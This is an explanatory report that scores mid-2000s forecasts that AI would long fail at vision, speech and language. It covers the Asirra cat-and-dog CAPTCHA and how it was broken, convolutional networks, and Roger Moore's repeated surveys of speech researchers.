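# Mid-2000s claims that AI would stay hard: which failed, which held, and why

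## Which claims are being scored, and what counts as failure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things people need intelligence for, such as recognising a face, following a conversation or driving a truck. The field dates from the mid-1950s, and its best-known forecasts predicted success too early. But between about 2003 and 2009, many scientists, economists and essayists predicted that machines would not gain a particular ability for decades, or ever, and most of them gave a reason. Here, a *mid-2000s claim* means a forecast of that kind, published or recorded in those years.

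Shortly afterwards one method, deep learning, came to dominate the field, and hardly any of these authors had expected it. Their claims therefore show how informed people reasoned about a technology just before it changed.

### AI before deep learning

For about its first thirty years, much of AI consisted of writing down knowledge in a form that programs could draw inferences from. Programmers asked experts for their rules or drew on their own common sense. The most ambitious such project was Cyc, started in 1984 by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. His staff typed in facts about the world, aiming for a program that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge puts typed questions to a hidden machine and cannot tell its answers from a person's. Lenat expected human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. *A.I. Gone Awry*, Kassan's 2006 attack on the whole field in *Skeptic* magazine,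 recounts that Lenat's principal co-worker left in 1994 and soon afterwards said that people generally viewed Cyc as a failed project. By the time the article appeared, hand-written rules were becoming less common in AI.

Statistics had taken their place, most thoroughly in speech recognition. In 1985 Fred Jelinek, a pioneer of the statistical approach, joked that his system got better every time he fired a linguist. A statistical recogniser contains few rules of grammar and works mainly from probabilities that a computer has calculated from recordings and text. An *n-gram* model, for instance, guesses the next word by how often each candidate has followed the previous few words. Hidden Markov models did a comparable job for sequences of sounds. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) gives an idea of how settled these methods looked. Roger Moore, a speech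 researcher at the University of Sheffield, had asked people at a leading workshop in 2003 to name the year in which various predictions would come true. When asked when most systems would have completely abandoned n-grams, 47 per cent of those who replied wrote "never". For hidden Markov models the figure was 41 per cent.

In computer vision, researchers had shifted from writing rules to choosing *features*, which are measurements they expect to be informative, such as the mix of colours in a photograph or the coarseness of its texture. A program computes the features, and a statistical method then learns which combinations go with which label. Golle (2008), in *Machine learning attacks against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*, used colour and texture features to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs with 80.6 per cent accuracy. The program needed no handwritten rule for cats, but it could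 learn only from what the features captured, and a person had to devise them. The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, also reported that vision programs handled ZIP codes, signatures and pedestrians reasonably well but failed completely when the task changed slightly.

Neural networks, meanwhile, were out of fashion. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function *f*:

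output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the inputs. The weights *w* and the offset *b* are the *parameters*, and *training* is the procedure that sets them. The computer takes an example with a known answer, measures how far the network's output is from that answer, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next example. It may do this many millions of times. People don't choose the final values and usually can't say what any one of them is for.

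The neural networks of the period were tiny. According to Kassan, a typical one had at most 64 input units, about as many units in a middle layer, and at most 256 output units. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, that comes to 64 × 64 + 64 × 256 = 20,480 weights. Large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can have hundreds of billions of weights.

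A network's layers matter as well as its size, provided that *f* is not a straight line. If each layer only multiplied and added, two layers would be no better than one, because multiplying by one table of weights and then by another has the same effect as multiplying once by a third. *10 Important Differences Between Brains and Computers* (Chatham, 2007) made this point against critics who had looked at the earliest networks, which had no middle layer, and dismissed the larger ones too. If *f* has a bend in it, a later layer can build on what an earlier one has found, combining edges into outlines and outlines into ears. *Deep learning* means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. The network learns the features in training, so researchers no longer have to invent them.

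The usual dividing line is 2012, when a deep network won the best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years, researchers in vision, speech and language had switched to deep networks. The underlying ideas were much older, but a careful sceptic who looked into neural networks before 2012 would have found mostly small programs that did limited tasks.

### The claims and their authors

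Most of the people who made the claims were competent, and several were eminent. The economists Levy and Murnane tried to work out in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) which jobs computers would take and which people would keep. The workshop that Moore surveyed drew the leading researchers in speech recognition. At Microsoft, Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) built *Asirra*, a security product that relied on the weakness of machine vision. It was a CAPTCHA, a website test that people should pass and programs should fail, and it asked visitors to pick out the cats among twelve photographs of cats and dogs.

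The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been criticising AI since the 1960s. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) took up the frame problem, broadly the difficulty of picking out what is relevant to a situation without checking everything one knows. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* sums up the objection that more knowledge or computing capacity will not enable a robot to cope with every situation.

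In June 2008 the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum published *The Singularity* (2008), a special issue on the idea that machines cleverer than people will soon design still cleverer ones and change the world beyond recognition. It included a piece by Koch and Tononi and short statements from Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel (no connection with the speech survey), and Douglas Hofstadter, who studies thinking by building computer models of it. The physicist Steve Hsu (2008) responded on his blog with *The Singularity, AI and IEEE*, and was even less impressed by the idea than some of the contributors. The neuroscientists Aamodt and Wang (2009) wrote *Computers vs. Brains* for the New York Times website in answer to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to out-think people within a few decades.

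| Date | Author | What machines would long be unable to do | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Speech researchers, surveyed by Roger Moore | Transcribe speech as accurately as an average person (mean answer 2039; 19% "never"); chat by telephone for ten minutes and pass for human (mean 2086; 34% "never") | None; the form asked only for a year |
| 2004 | Levy and Murnane | Drive in traffic; do expert thinking and complex communication | No one can state the rules that people follow in these tasks |
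| 2006 | Kassan | Reach human-level intelligence, including the use of ordinary language | The brain is too complex to model, and fifty years of work have failed |
| March 2007 | Chatham | Become intelligent while ignoring how brains differ from computers | Brains differ in ten ways, among them a memory searched by content |
| April 2007 | Dreyfus | Respond sensibly to whatever situation comes up | People find what is relevant through being at home in a world, which stored knowledge cannot replace |
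| 2007 | Elson and colleagues | Sort twelve photographs of cats and dogs (chance of success at most 1 in 54,000) | Machine vision is too weak |
| June 2008 | Koch and Tononi | Realise that a picture shows a robbery, unless a programmer has written in the rule | Labelling the objects in a scene is not understanding it |
| June 2008 | Hsu | Pass a strong version of the Turing test in Hsu's lifetime | Evolution packed a vast amount of information into brains, and AI would have to replicate the process |
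| June 2008 | Gordon Moore, in IEEE Spectrum | Match what people do with their fingers and bodies | Evolution produced far more than intellect |
| June 2008 | Douglas Hofstadter, in IEEE Spectrum | Bring about the singularity in the next couple of centuries | Life and intelligence are more complex than enthusiasts think |
| March 2009 | Aamodt and Wang | Out-think people within a few decades | A memory the size of a brain's would draw nearly a gigawatt in 2025 |

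This report includes these eleven claims because someone stated each one clearly, in most cases with a reason. They are not a random sample of opinion, so the share that failed is a poor guide to the share of all sceptics who were wrong. Many experts were hopeful. Across all the items in the 2003 speech survey, the most common answers fell between 2010 and 2015.

Some of the authors also hedged. Elson and colleagues gave their odds "barring a major advance in machine vision". Chatham wrote only that the differences "may be crucial" for building AI. Koch and Tononi expected programs to label thousands of common objects "very soon". Gordon Moore admitted that he did not know where his scepticism came from. In the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a true general intelligence would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old,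 the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He guessed that these might take ten years or a hundred, which is too wide a range to count as a forecast of failure.

### The scoring rule

Each claim gets two marks, one for its *premise* (the fact the author started from) and one for its *conclusion* (the forecast the author drew from it). Each mark can be true, false, partly true or not testable, as of December 2026.

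Driving shows why one mark would not be enough, because Levy and Murnane described the human skill correctly but drew a false conclusion from it. They observed that a truck driver takes in a constant stream of sights, sounds and vibrations and handles them by rules that nobody can write out. That was true in 2004 and still is. They concluded that driving in traffic was not a job for computers, but *The Second Machine Age* (2014), by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, reported that Google's self-driving software had started to overturn this conclusion within a few years. Levy and Murnane's mistake was to infer that no machine could follow rules that nobody can write. The economist David Autor, who had worked with them, described the way round this in 2014. Computer scientists build machines that learn from human examples and infer the rules that people apply without being able to state them.

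Many of the claims have no date, so a writer who called something "hard to imagine" or "insurmountable" could go on saying "not yet" indefinitely. It seems fairest to read such phrases as meaning at least "not in the next twenty years or so". The conclusion is then false if the ability existed by December 2026 and otherwise true so far, which is also the most anyone can grant to Hofstadter's two centuries. This reading is rather generous to the writers, since few people who call a barrier insurmountable have only two decades in mind. The wording can also make it unclear whether a claim is a forecast. Kassan called natural language "thus far an insurmountable barrier", and "thus far" makes this a remark about the past, but the article's subtitle calls the search for AI futile, which is a forecast.

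Hedges count in the author's favour. For example, the odds that Elson and colleagues gave would be wrong only if someone beat those odds without a major advance in machine vision.

A single extreme answer can also distort a survey average. The mean answer for human-level transcription was 2039, but only about a hundred people returned the form, a fifth of them answered "never" to this item, and one of the others wrote 3827. Without that one answer, the mean drops to about 2018, or earlier if some people left the item blank. The share who answered "never" is a better guide to how pessimistic respondents were.

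The same survey illustrates the difference between *capability*, what a machine can do, and *adoption*, how far people use it. Nineteen per cent of respondents thought speech recognition would never equal an average human transcriber, while 47 per cent thought most text would never be dictated to a machine. A person can consistently expect machines to transcribe accurately and people to go on typing. When Moore had put similar questions to the 1997 workshop, many there were sure that dictation software would come with most new computers but much less sure that anyone would use it. A claim about capability therefore fails once a working system does the task at the level and under the conditions the author described, even if the system is rare or the law forbids its use. A staged demonstration is not enough. Cost counts only where the author made it part of the claim, as Aamodt and Wang did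 when they wrote that an artificial brain would be far too expensive to run.

Some claims fall outside the rule. The clearest example is in *Artificial Intelligence Is Lost in the Woods* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), where the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter called it "hugely unlikely, though not impossible" that anyone would ever build a conscious mind out of software. Gelernter argued that a computer fetches and executes one instruction after another, whatever program it is running. A person sorting a deck of cards can do the same thing, and nobody expects the sorting to produce a new mind, however fast it goes. The standard reply is that a brain also consists of parts that are not conscious. Gelernter answered that neurons produce a mind because of their chemistry, much as water molecules and not krypton atoms produce water, and that there is no reason to expect the same from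 computer instructions.

No laboratory result could confirm or refute Gelernter's conclusion, so it gets the mark *not testable*. Gelernter himself said that because consciousness is subjective, with any other being "we can only guess, not test".

Gelernter was optimistic about how machines could behave. He thought an unconscious intelligence "certainly could be built out of software", and that even a mind in a box, with no body, could pass the Turing test. The essay therefore shouldn't be listed as a failed prediction just because machines now hold conversations. But he was wrong that AI would stay lost until researchers modelled what he called the cognitive continuum, the slide from concentrated reasoning through daydreaming to sleep. The field moved ahead after 2012 without modelling it.

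Koch and Tononi, by contrast, proposed a test for consciousness. They would show a machine a still from the film *Repo Man*, in which one man points a gun, another has his hands up and bottles line the shelves, and ask what is going on. A conscious machine should answer that it is a robbery in a liquor store, and should do as well as a person on any other picture. If Gelernter is right, a correct answer would not settle whether the machine is conscious. But whether a program can answer correctly is a matter of fact, so that part of the claim can be scored.

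## Why did recognising pictures stop being something only people could do?

Explaining a robbery from a film is still hard for a machine. Telling cats from dogs is much easier, yet in 2007 Elson and colleagues expected even that task to keep programs out of websites. Their claim is useful because it included a number, and because other researchers spent the next seven years trying to get programs to classify the same collection of photographs.

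### The odds the designers gave

Websites use CAPTCHAs mainly to stop spammers' programs from opening accounts by the thousand. The usual kind showed distorted letters. By 2007, programs could recognise a single clear letter about as well as people could, so designers ran the letters together and added noise, which drove away human visitors too. In the patent application *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets*, Elson, Howell and Douceur (2009) argued that photographs would leave a much wider gap between people and programs. Asirra, a CAPTCHA that used photographs, took them from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for stray animals. Shelter volunteers had already sorted more than three million of them into cats and dogs, and the collection grew by nearly 10,000 a day.

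The test is hard to pass by guessing because a program must label all twelve photographs correctly. If it labels each one correctly with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it passes with probability *p*¹². Tossing a coin for each photograph therefore succeeds, on average, once in 4,096 attempts.

The designers allowed for a program that did somewhat better than chance. According to Kaggle, a company that later ran a contest on these photographs, computer vision experts had said in an informal poll that it would be difficult to beat 60 per cent accuracy per photograph without a major advance. At 60 per cent, a program would pass the whole test about once in 459 attempts, or 0.2 per cent of the time. Golle gives the same percentage as the designers' estimate for an attack by machine vision.

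The figure of 1 in 54,000, which is worse than tossing a coin, seems to come from two extra rules for visitors who try more than once.

One rule forgave slips. A visitor with eleven right answers out of twelve did not pass but earned partial credit, and if the next attempt also had at least eleven right, it counted as a pass. Microsoft's *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit* gives the probabilities. Let α be the chance of getting all twelve right, β the chance of exactly eleven, and γ = α + β the chance of at least eleven. The average number of attempts before a pass then works out at

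(1 + β) / (α + βγ)

For a coin-tosser that is 3,957 attempts, barely fewer than 4,096. For a 60 per cent program it is 404, down from 459.

The other rule penalised repeated failure. Each visitor starts with a stock of tokens, say 100. Every answer uses up one token, and every right answer adds a few (five in the patent application's example). To get in after running out, a visitor must give one right answer to gain more tokens, then a second before those are gone. A visitor guessing at random would need about 4,096 × 4,096 ÷ 5, or 3.4 million, attempts. A person who solves 99 challenges in 100 would be penalised once in ten billion tries.

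If the 60 per cent program faces both rules, and a right answer earns three tokens instead of the five in the example, the result is 404 × 404 ÷ 3, or about 54,400. The published odds rested on the experts' 60 per cent figure and the two rules, and probably came from this calculation.

The human score of 99.6 per cent seems to have been raised by the rules as well. In Microsoft's experiments, partial credit cut the share of people rejected after two challenges from 2.8 per cent to 0.4 per cent, which leaves 99.6 per cent passing. If 2.8 per cent of people failed twice running without partial credit, about 17 per cent failed any one challenge (0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.028), assuming that the two failures were independent. That means people classified roughly 98.5 per cent of individual photographs correctly. They were very good at this, but they made some mistakes and had trouble with kittens and puppies.

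### How the odds collapsed

Asirra appeared in October 2007. In March 2008 Golle posted an attack that exceeded the 60 per cent ceiling, labelling 82.7 per cent of the photographs correctly. The program used support-vector machines, a standard statistical method that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of measurements. It was trained on 8,000 labelled photographs and passed the full test of twelve photographs about 10 per cent of the time.

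Partial credit had hardly helped a weak program, but by the formula above it would have raised this program's success rate from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent, and Golle advised against using it. The token rule, with three tokens for a right answer, would have let through only about 3 per cent of the program's attempts. Golle thought Asirra remained usable if its owners set the safeguards carefully.

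Even 3 per cent is more than a thousand times better than 1 in 54,000. The designers had made an exception for a major advance in machine vision, but colour and texture measurements fed to a support-vector machine were ordinary tools in 2008, so their conclusion was false even with that exception. The experts had been wrong by 23 percentage points about accuracy on a single photograph. The designers raised that accuracy to the twelfth power to get the odds of passing the test, so their estimate was wrong by a factor of nearly fifty.

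In 2012 Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues reported in *Cats and Dogs* that their program could tell the two animals apart with 92.9 per cent accuracy by looking for faces. Cats and dogs bend, curl up and stretch, so programs had trouble finding the whole animal. On a standard detection test, a leading method scored 54 per cent for bicycles but 32 for cats and 22 for dogs. A face keeps its shape better, so the researchers built separate models of cat and dog faces. Each had a coarse template for the head, joined by imaginary springs to eight finer templates for its parts. The program searched each photograph for the place where the templates best matched the edges in the image without stretching the springs too far. A support-vector machine then classified the photograph using its best cat score and best dog score.

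The face models learned from fewer than 4,000 photographs, but people had drawn a box round the head in every one. None of the photographs came from Asirra, yet the program would have passed the full test 42 per cent of the time. The token rule would not stop a program with that pass rate either. When each right answer earns five tokens, any program that passes more than about one challenge in five earns tokens faster than it uses them.

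Deep learning arrived only at this point. BigDATAwire (2013) reported in October that Kaggle had opened a contest on the Asirra photographs, partly to see what deep learning could do with them, and still gave Golle's 82.7 per cent as the state of the art. The winner, Pierre Sermanet, got 98.9 per cent right with a neural network library written during a doctorate, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*. That is about as accurate as people were in Microsoft's experiments, if the estimate of 98.5 per cent is right.

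| Attempt | Method | Right per photograph | All twelve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Chance | 50% | 0.02% |
| Experts' ceiling, 2007 | None; a guess | 60% | 0.2% |
| Golle, 2008 | Colour and texture features | 82.7% | 10% |
| Parkhi and colleagues, 2012 | Face templates built on edges | 92.9% | 42% |
| Sermanet, 2013–14 | Deep neural network | 98.9% | 88% |

Nearly half of the rise in the last column came before deep learning, from conventional classifiers trained on labelled photographs. These older methods accounted for even more of the improvement in accuracy per photograph, cutting the error rate from the experts' 40 per cent to about 7 per cent. But deep learning made the largest proportional improvement, removing more than five-sixths of the remaining errors, while each of the two earlier steps had removed a little over half. Some of the progress came from having more data, since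 Kaggle's entrants had over 23,000 labelled photographs to learn from, about three times as many as Golle.

### Why vision looked so hard

The experts in the poll had good reason to think vision was difficult. A digital photograph reaches a program as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. If a cat moves a few centimetres to the left, most of the numbers change. They change again if it turns its head, if someone draws the curtains or if it sits on a different sofa. Compared number by number, a picture of a black cat on a white rug may be closer to one of a black dog on the same rug than to one of the same cat on grass. A program has to give the same label to a practically endless set of images of one object, and a different label to images of other things that look much like them. The Elson, Howell and Douceur application relied on this difficulty, citing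 the variety of backgrounds, angles, poses and lighting in Petfinder's pictures.

The benchmarks of the period hid how far programs were from coping with objects that move, turn or change size. Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo showed this in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (2008) with a deliberately crude program, modelled on the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex. It registered edges at different angles but had no special means of handling such changes, so it should have done badly. Yet it beat the best published systems on Caltech-101, a widely used collection of photographs in 101 categories.

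Then the researchers made a test that looked easier, with only two categories, cars and aeroplanes. They generated the images from three-dimensional models so they could control how much each object's position, size and angle varied. The crude program did well when there was little variation, but its accuracy fell towards chance as the variation grew. It had succeeded on Caltech-101 without solving the main problem, because photographers tend to put an object in the middle, at a convenient size and from a familiar side, and because backgrounds give clues. Parkhi and colleagues noted another weakness of such collections, which mostly tested whether programs could separate things that look nothing alike, such as an aeroplane and a cat.

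A sceptic in 2008 was right to distrust the published scores, and Steve Hsu's remark that year that a frog sees better than any program was defensible. The premise behind Asirra, that machine vision was weak, was true of vision in general but false of the task its designers chose, where a program only had to pick one of two labels and could often pick correctly using colour and texture. The premise is therefore rated *partly true*.

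The older methods also did worse without hints. When Parkhi and colleagues' best program had to find the animal's outline itself, it named the right breed, out of 37, about 57 per cent of the time. That is far above the 3 per cent that guessing would give, but the program recognised only 4 per cent of the American pit bull terriers.

### What a convolutional network does differently

Sermanet's program was a *convolutional network*, a neural network designed for images. The idea was not new. Yann LeCun, who had taught Sermanet, trained such networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s. Its basic part is a *filter*, a small grid of weights. Here is one that responds to vertical edges:

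| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |

The computer lays the filter over a patch of the image three points wide and three high, multiplies each brightness by the weight on top of it, and adds up the results. On a plain wall, the positive and negative products cancel and the sum is zero. If the left side of the patch is dark (brightness 10) and the right side is bright (200), the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. The computer repeats this at every position in the image, and the sums form a new grid that shows where the image contains that kind of edge.

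The network applies the same filter weights across the whole image, so once it has learned to detect an ear in one corner, it can detect one in any other. It also needs far fewer weights. A unit connected to every number in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image would need 150,528 weights, while a three-by-three filter needs nine for each of the three colours, or 27 in total.

Next, the network replaces every negative number in the map with zero, which gives the middle layer the bend it needs to be useful. Many networks then shrink the map by keeping only the largest number in each small block. A small shift alters nearly every number in the original image, but an edge that moves by one point often stays in the same block, so the output hardly changes.

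A second layer of filters works on the maps from the first, a third on the maps from the second, and so on. The filters in each layer cover a wider area of the original image than those in the layer before. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and then to parts such as eyes or wheels. The last layers turn these responses into a score for every possible label.

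None of that would help much if people had to choose the weights. Parkhi and colleagues also used filters and combined small parts into larger ones, but people had decided beforehand that the program should measure the directions of edges, treat a face as eight parts, and look at the head. In a convolutional network, training sets the filters in every layer. If whiskers help to separate cats from dogs, some filters will come to respond to whiskers, even though nobody programmed them to.

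People still choose the number of layers and the size of the filters, and the sliding filter builds in one fact, that an object remains the same object when it moves across the picture. The network has to learn most of the rest from examples, including how light and pose change an animal's appearance, and this takes many examples and a lot of arithmetic.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers gathered from the web and paid people to label, supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories for a yearly contest. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the contest counted an error if none was right. The winning error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters.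 Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best entry from any other team.

Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. To get more out of the photographs, the team also cropped them at random, mirrored them and shifted their colours, which trained the network on the kinds of change that had made computer vision look hopeless. By 2015 the best networks had an error rate below 4 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a researcher who had practised on the categories before taking the same test.

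The learned features were also useful for other tasks. According to KDnuggets, the runner-up in the cat and dog contest seems to have extracted features with a ready-made network from Berkeley that had been trained on ImageNet. Koch and Tononi had complained in 2008 that vision programs failed completely when the task changed slightly. Five years later, someone could adapt a network to a different task by retraining only its last step. The same approach soon spread to medical scans, satellite images and the cameras of driverless cars.

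### What machines can see now

Picture CAPTCHAs remained in use for a while after Asirra by setting harder tasks, such as selecting every square of a street scene that contained a traffic light. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Andreas Plesner, Tobias Vontobel and Roger Wattenhofer reported that a freely available recognition network, once retrained, solved all the challenges they tried from Google's version. They also found that Google's decision to let a visitor through depended heavily on cookies and browsing history, so the pictures no longer did much to distinguish people from programs.

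Some designers now look for ways in which machines see differently from people, rather than for objects that machines cannot recognise. Researchers had long known that changes too small for a person to see can make a network give an absurd answer about an image. In a CAPTCHA the changes can be visible, as long as people still understand the picture. *Seeing Through the Mask* (2024) tested visible patterns inspired by those that the company hCaptcha lays over its images, and found that quite simple ones could badly disrupt vision models. This advantage is narrower than the one Asirra's designers thought they had, and it may not last, because networks can be trained on pictures with these patterns too.

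Recognition is now part of general-purpose systems, as the leading large language models have accepted images along with text since about 2023. Most of them cut the picture into small squares, turn each square into a list of numbers and process these lists much as they process words. They depend far less on sliding filters than the networks of 2012 did, which suggests that learning the features from data mattered more than using sliding filters.

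These models can both label a scene and describe it. Shown a scene like the one from *Repo Man*, a current model can say that it looks like a robbery in a liquor store, though no programmer has written it a rule about robberies. Koch and Tononi were right that labelling objects is not the same as understanding a scene, but wrong that a machine would need a rule supplied by a programmer. They also set a stricter condition, that the machine should do as well as a person on any other picture, and results on that are more mixed.

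*Vision language models are blind* (2024), by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, tested four leading models on very simple puzzles, such as whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross, or how many squares sit inside one another. The models averaged 58 per cent. For *BLINK* (2024), Xingyu Fu and colleagues collected questions that people can answer almost at a glance, including which of two points is nearer to the camera and how the camera has moved between two photographs. People scored about 96 per cent, the best model scored 51, and guessing would have scored 38. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Andrei Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects at odd angles and in odd places, such as a chair lying on its back. Recognition networks of that time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet.

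All of these tests are older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores set a minimum for what machines can do now, and the gaps have probably shrunk. A result from 2025 may help explain why they existed. An Vo and colleagues, in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, adding a fourth stripe to a three-striped logo or a fifth leg to a dog, and asked models to count. The models were right 17 per cent of the time on average. They mostly gave the usual number, apparently recognising the dog without counting its legs. Ordinary photographs would not have revealed this, because the usual number is correct for them.

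## Why did slow past progress mislead the experts?

The vision experts who guessed that programs would not beat 60 per cent at telling cats from dogs gave their opinion only once. Speech researchers answered largely the same questions five times in 24 years, so we can see how their opinions changed as the technology did. They were most pessimistic in 2009, just before deep learning transformed their field. The surveys did not ask for reasons, but many respondents seem to have relied on the *argument from slow progress*, which holds that a field that has advanced slowly so far will continue to do so.

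### The same questions every six years

Roger Moore first surveyed attendees of ASRU, a workshop on automatic speech recognition and understanding, in 1997. He gave them twelve statements, such as "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive", and asked them to write the year in which they expected each to become true, or an X for "never". He repeated the survey every six years and added new statements, several of them predictions by Ray Kurzweil.

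The 1997 answers were so negative that the organisers worried about their effect on funding agencies and agreed not to publish them. Moore published them in 2005, together with the answers from 2003. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compared all five surveys on the original twelve statements.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
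| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median year given | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years away | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| "Never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |

The median is the middle answer, with "never" ranked after every date. (The 2005 paper gives 24 per cent "never" for 2003, apparently because it counts all twenty statements on that year's form.) In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the median date moved eighteen years further off. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future seemed generally no nearer than before. In the twelve years after 2009, the median date moved by only two years.

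Some of the "never" answers had little to do with doubts about machines. One statement was "No more need for speech research", and another was that people would go hoarse from talking to computers and buy keyboards as a relief. These two statements account for about half of the "never" answers in 2003. Without them, the shares of "never" answers are roughly 8, 13, 17, 8 and 1 per cent, which are lower but rise and fall in the same way. The last figure is weak evidence because only 21 people answered in 2021.

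The experts probably did not calculate many of the dates they gave. In both early surveys, the most common answers were about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 answered "in 10 years" to every statement and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

Four of the statements are worth following in detail. The table gives the median year, with the share of "never" after it.

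| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020, 9% | 2030, 19% | 2035, 19% | 2030, 4% | 2030, 0% |
| A person can talk to a machine by telephone for over ten minutes without noticing | 2050, 30% | 2050, 34% | 2050, 36% | 2035, 5% | 2030, 0% |
| Most recognisers have completely abandoned n-grams | – | 2100, 47% | 2045, 35% | 2030, 9% | 2030, 0% |
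| Most recognisers have completely abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040, 41% | 2033, 29% | 2025, 9% | 2025, 0% |

The last two rows belong together, since they are about the methods that the respondents themselves were using.

### Two methods that looked permanent

A recogniser of 2003 cut a recording into about a hundred slices a second and measured how much energy each slice contained at different pitches. It then looked for the sequence of words that made this product as large as possible:

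P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor is the probability of those measurements if someone said those words. The second is the probability that someone would say those words.

The first factor came from a *hidden Markov model*. The model represents each sound in a word, such as the three in "cat", as a short chain of states, typically a beginning, a middle and an end. Each state has a probability of lasting for another slice, and a table or curve showing which measurements it tends to produce. If the probability of staying is 0.8, the state lasts five slices on average, or a twentieth of a second, but it can last two slices or twelve, so the same model can fit both a clipped vowel and a drawled one. The states are "hidden" because the program has only the measurements and must work out which states probably produced them.

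An *n-gram* model supplied the second factor. "The soup is too salty" and "the soup is two salty" sound identical, so the program cannot tell from the measurements which is right and uses counts from a large body of text. "Is two salty" hardly ever occurs there. If "is too" occurs 10,000 times and "is too salty" 20 times, the probability of "salty" after "is too" is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2 per cent.

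The model is weak because it predicts each word from only the last few. In "the keys in the pocket of my old coat are missing", a model that uses the previous two words has only "old coat" to predict the verb from, and will probably predict "is". Using more words doesn't help much, because there are too few examples of longer sequences. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion sequences of three, and most of them never appear in any collection of text.

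Researchers knew that these methods were not good enough. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to calculate how much recorded speech a recogniser would need in order to match a human listener. The usual measure is the *word error rate*, which adds up the words that a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divides by the number of words spoken. In one set of results for broadcast news, a system trained on 8 hours of speech had an error rate of 26.4 per cent, and with 140 hours it had 21.0 per cent. The points in between lay close to a straight line when Moore plotted them against the logarithm of the hours. Every tenfold increase in training speech removed about 4.3 percentage points:

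error rate = 21.0 − 4.34 × log₁₀(hours ÷ 140)

Moore estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech. The formula predicts an error rate of 13 per cent for a system trained on that much speech, and zero at about 9.6 million hours. In other results the error rate fell faster as training data increased, so Moore's estimates ranged from 600,000 to 10 million hours, or 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that collecting more data would not be enough and that researchers needed a method that learned more from each hour.

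Scharenborg (2007), in *Reaching over the gap*, reached the same conclusion and wrote that accuracy was levelling off below the human level. But Dusan and Rabiner (2005) described a field split between people who thought more data would close the gap and people who wanted radical changes.

It was therefore common to think that the standard methods would never match people, and that nobody would ever replace those methods. One reason may be that a new method usually starts out worse. Scharenborg mentioned that a change of approach might reduce accuracy at first, and anyone who tried one would have had to compete with systems that hundreds of people had been tuning for twenty years.

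### What replaced them

In December 2009, the same month as the gloomiest survey, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reported that a deep neural network had beaten other techniques at identifying speech sounds on a standard test. At first, speech recognizers kept the chain of states and used such networks only to estimate how well each slice of sound fitted each state.

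In 2012 Hinton and colleagues from four research groups published their results together. On one test of telephone conversations, the old method had an error rate of 27.4 per cent after training on 309 hours of speech. With a deep network and the same training data, the rate was 18.5 per cent. The old method needed 2,000 hours to reach 18.6 per cent. Moore had asked for this kind of change nine years earlier.

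Later systems dropped the chain of states as well. A single network, trained on recordings paired with transcripts, turns sound into text. It can draw on the whole sentence so far when it chooses the next word, so "keys" can still influence "are" eight words later. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) compared three current recognisers, Whisper, Parakeet and OWSM, all of which work this way. Although these networks no longer use hidden Markov models, some are still trained with a calculation taken from them, which lines up the sound with the text.

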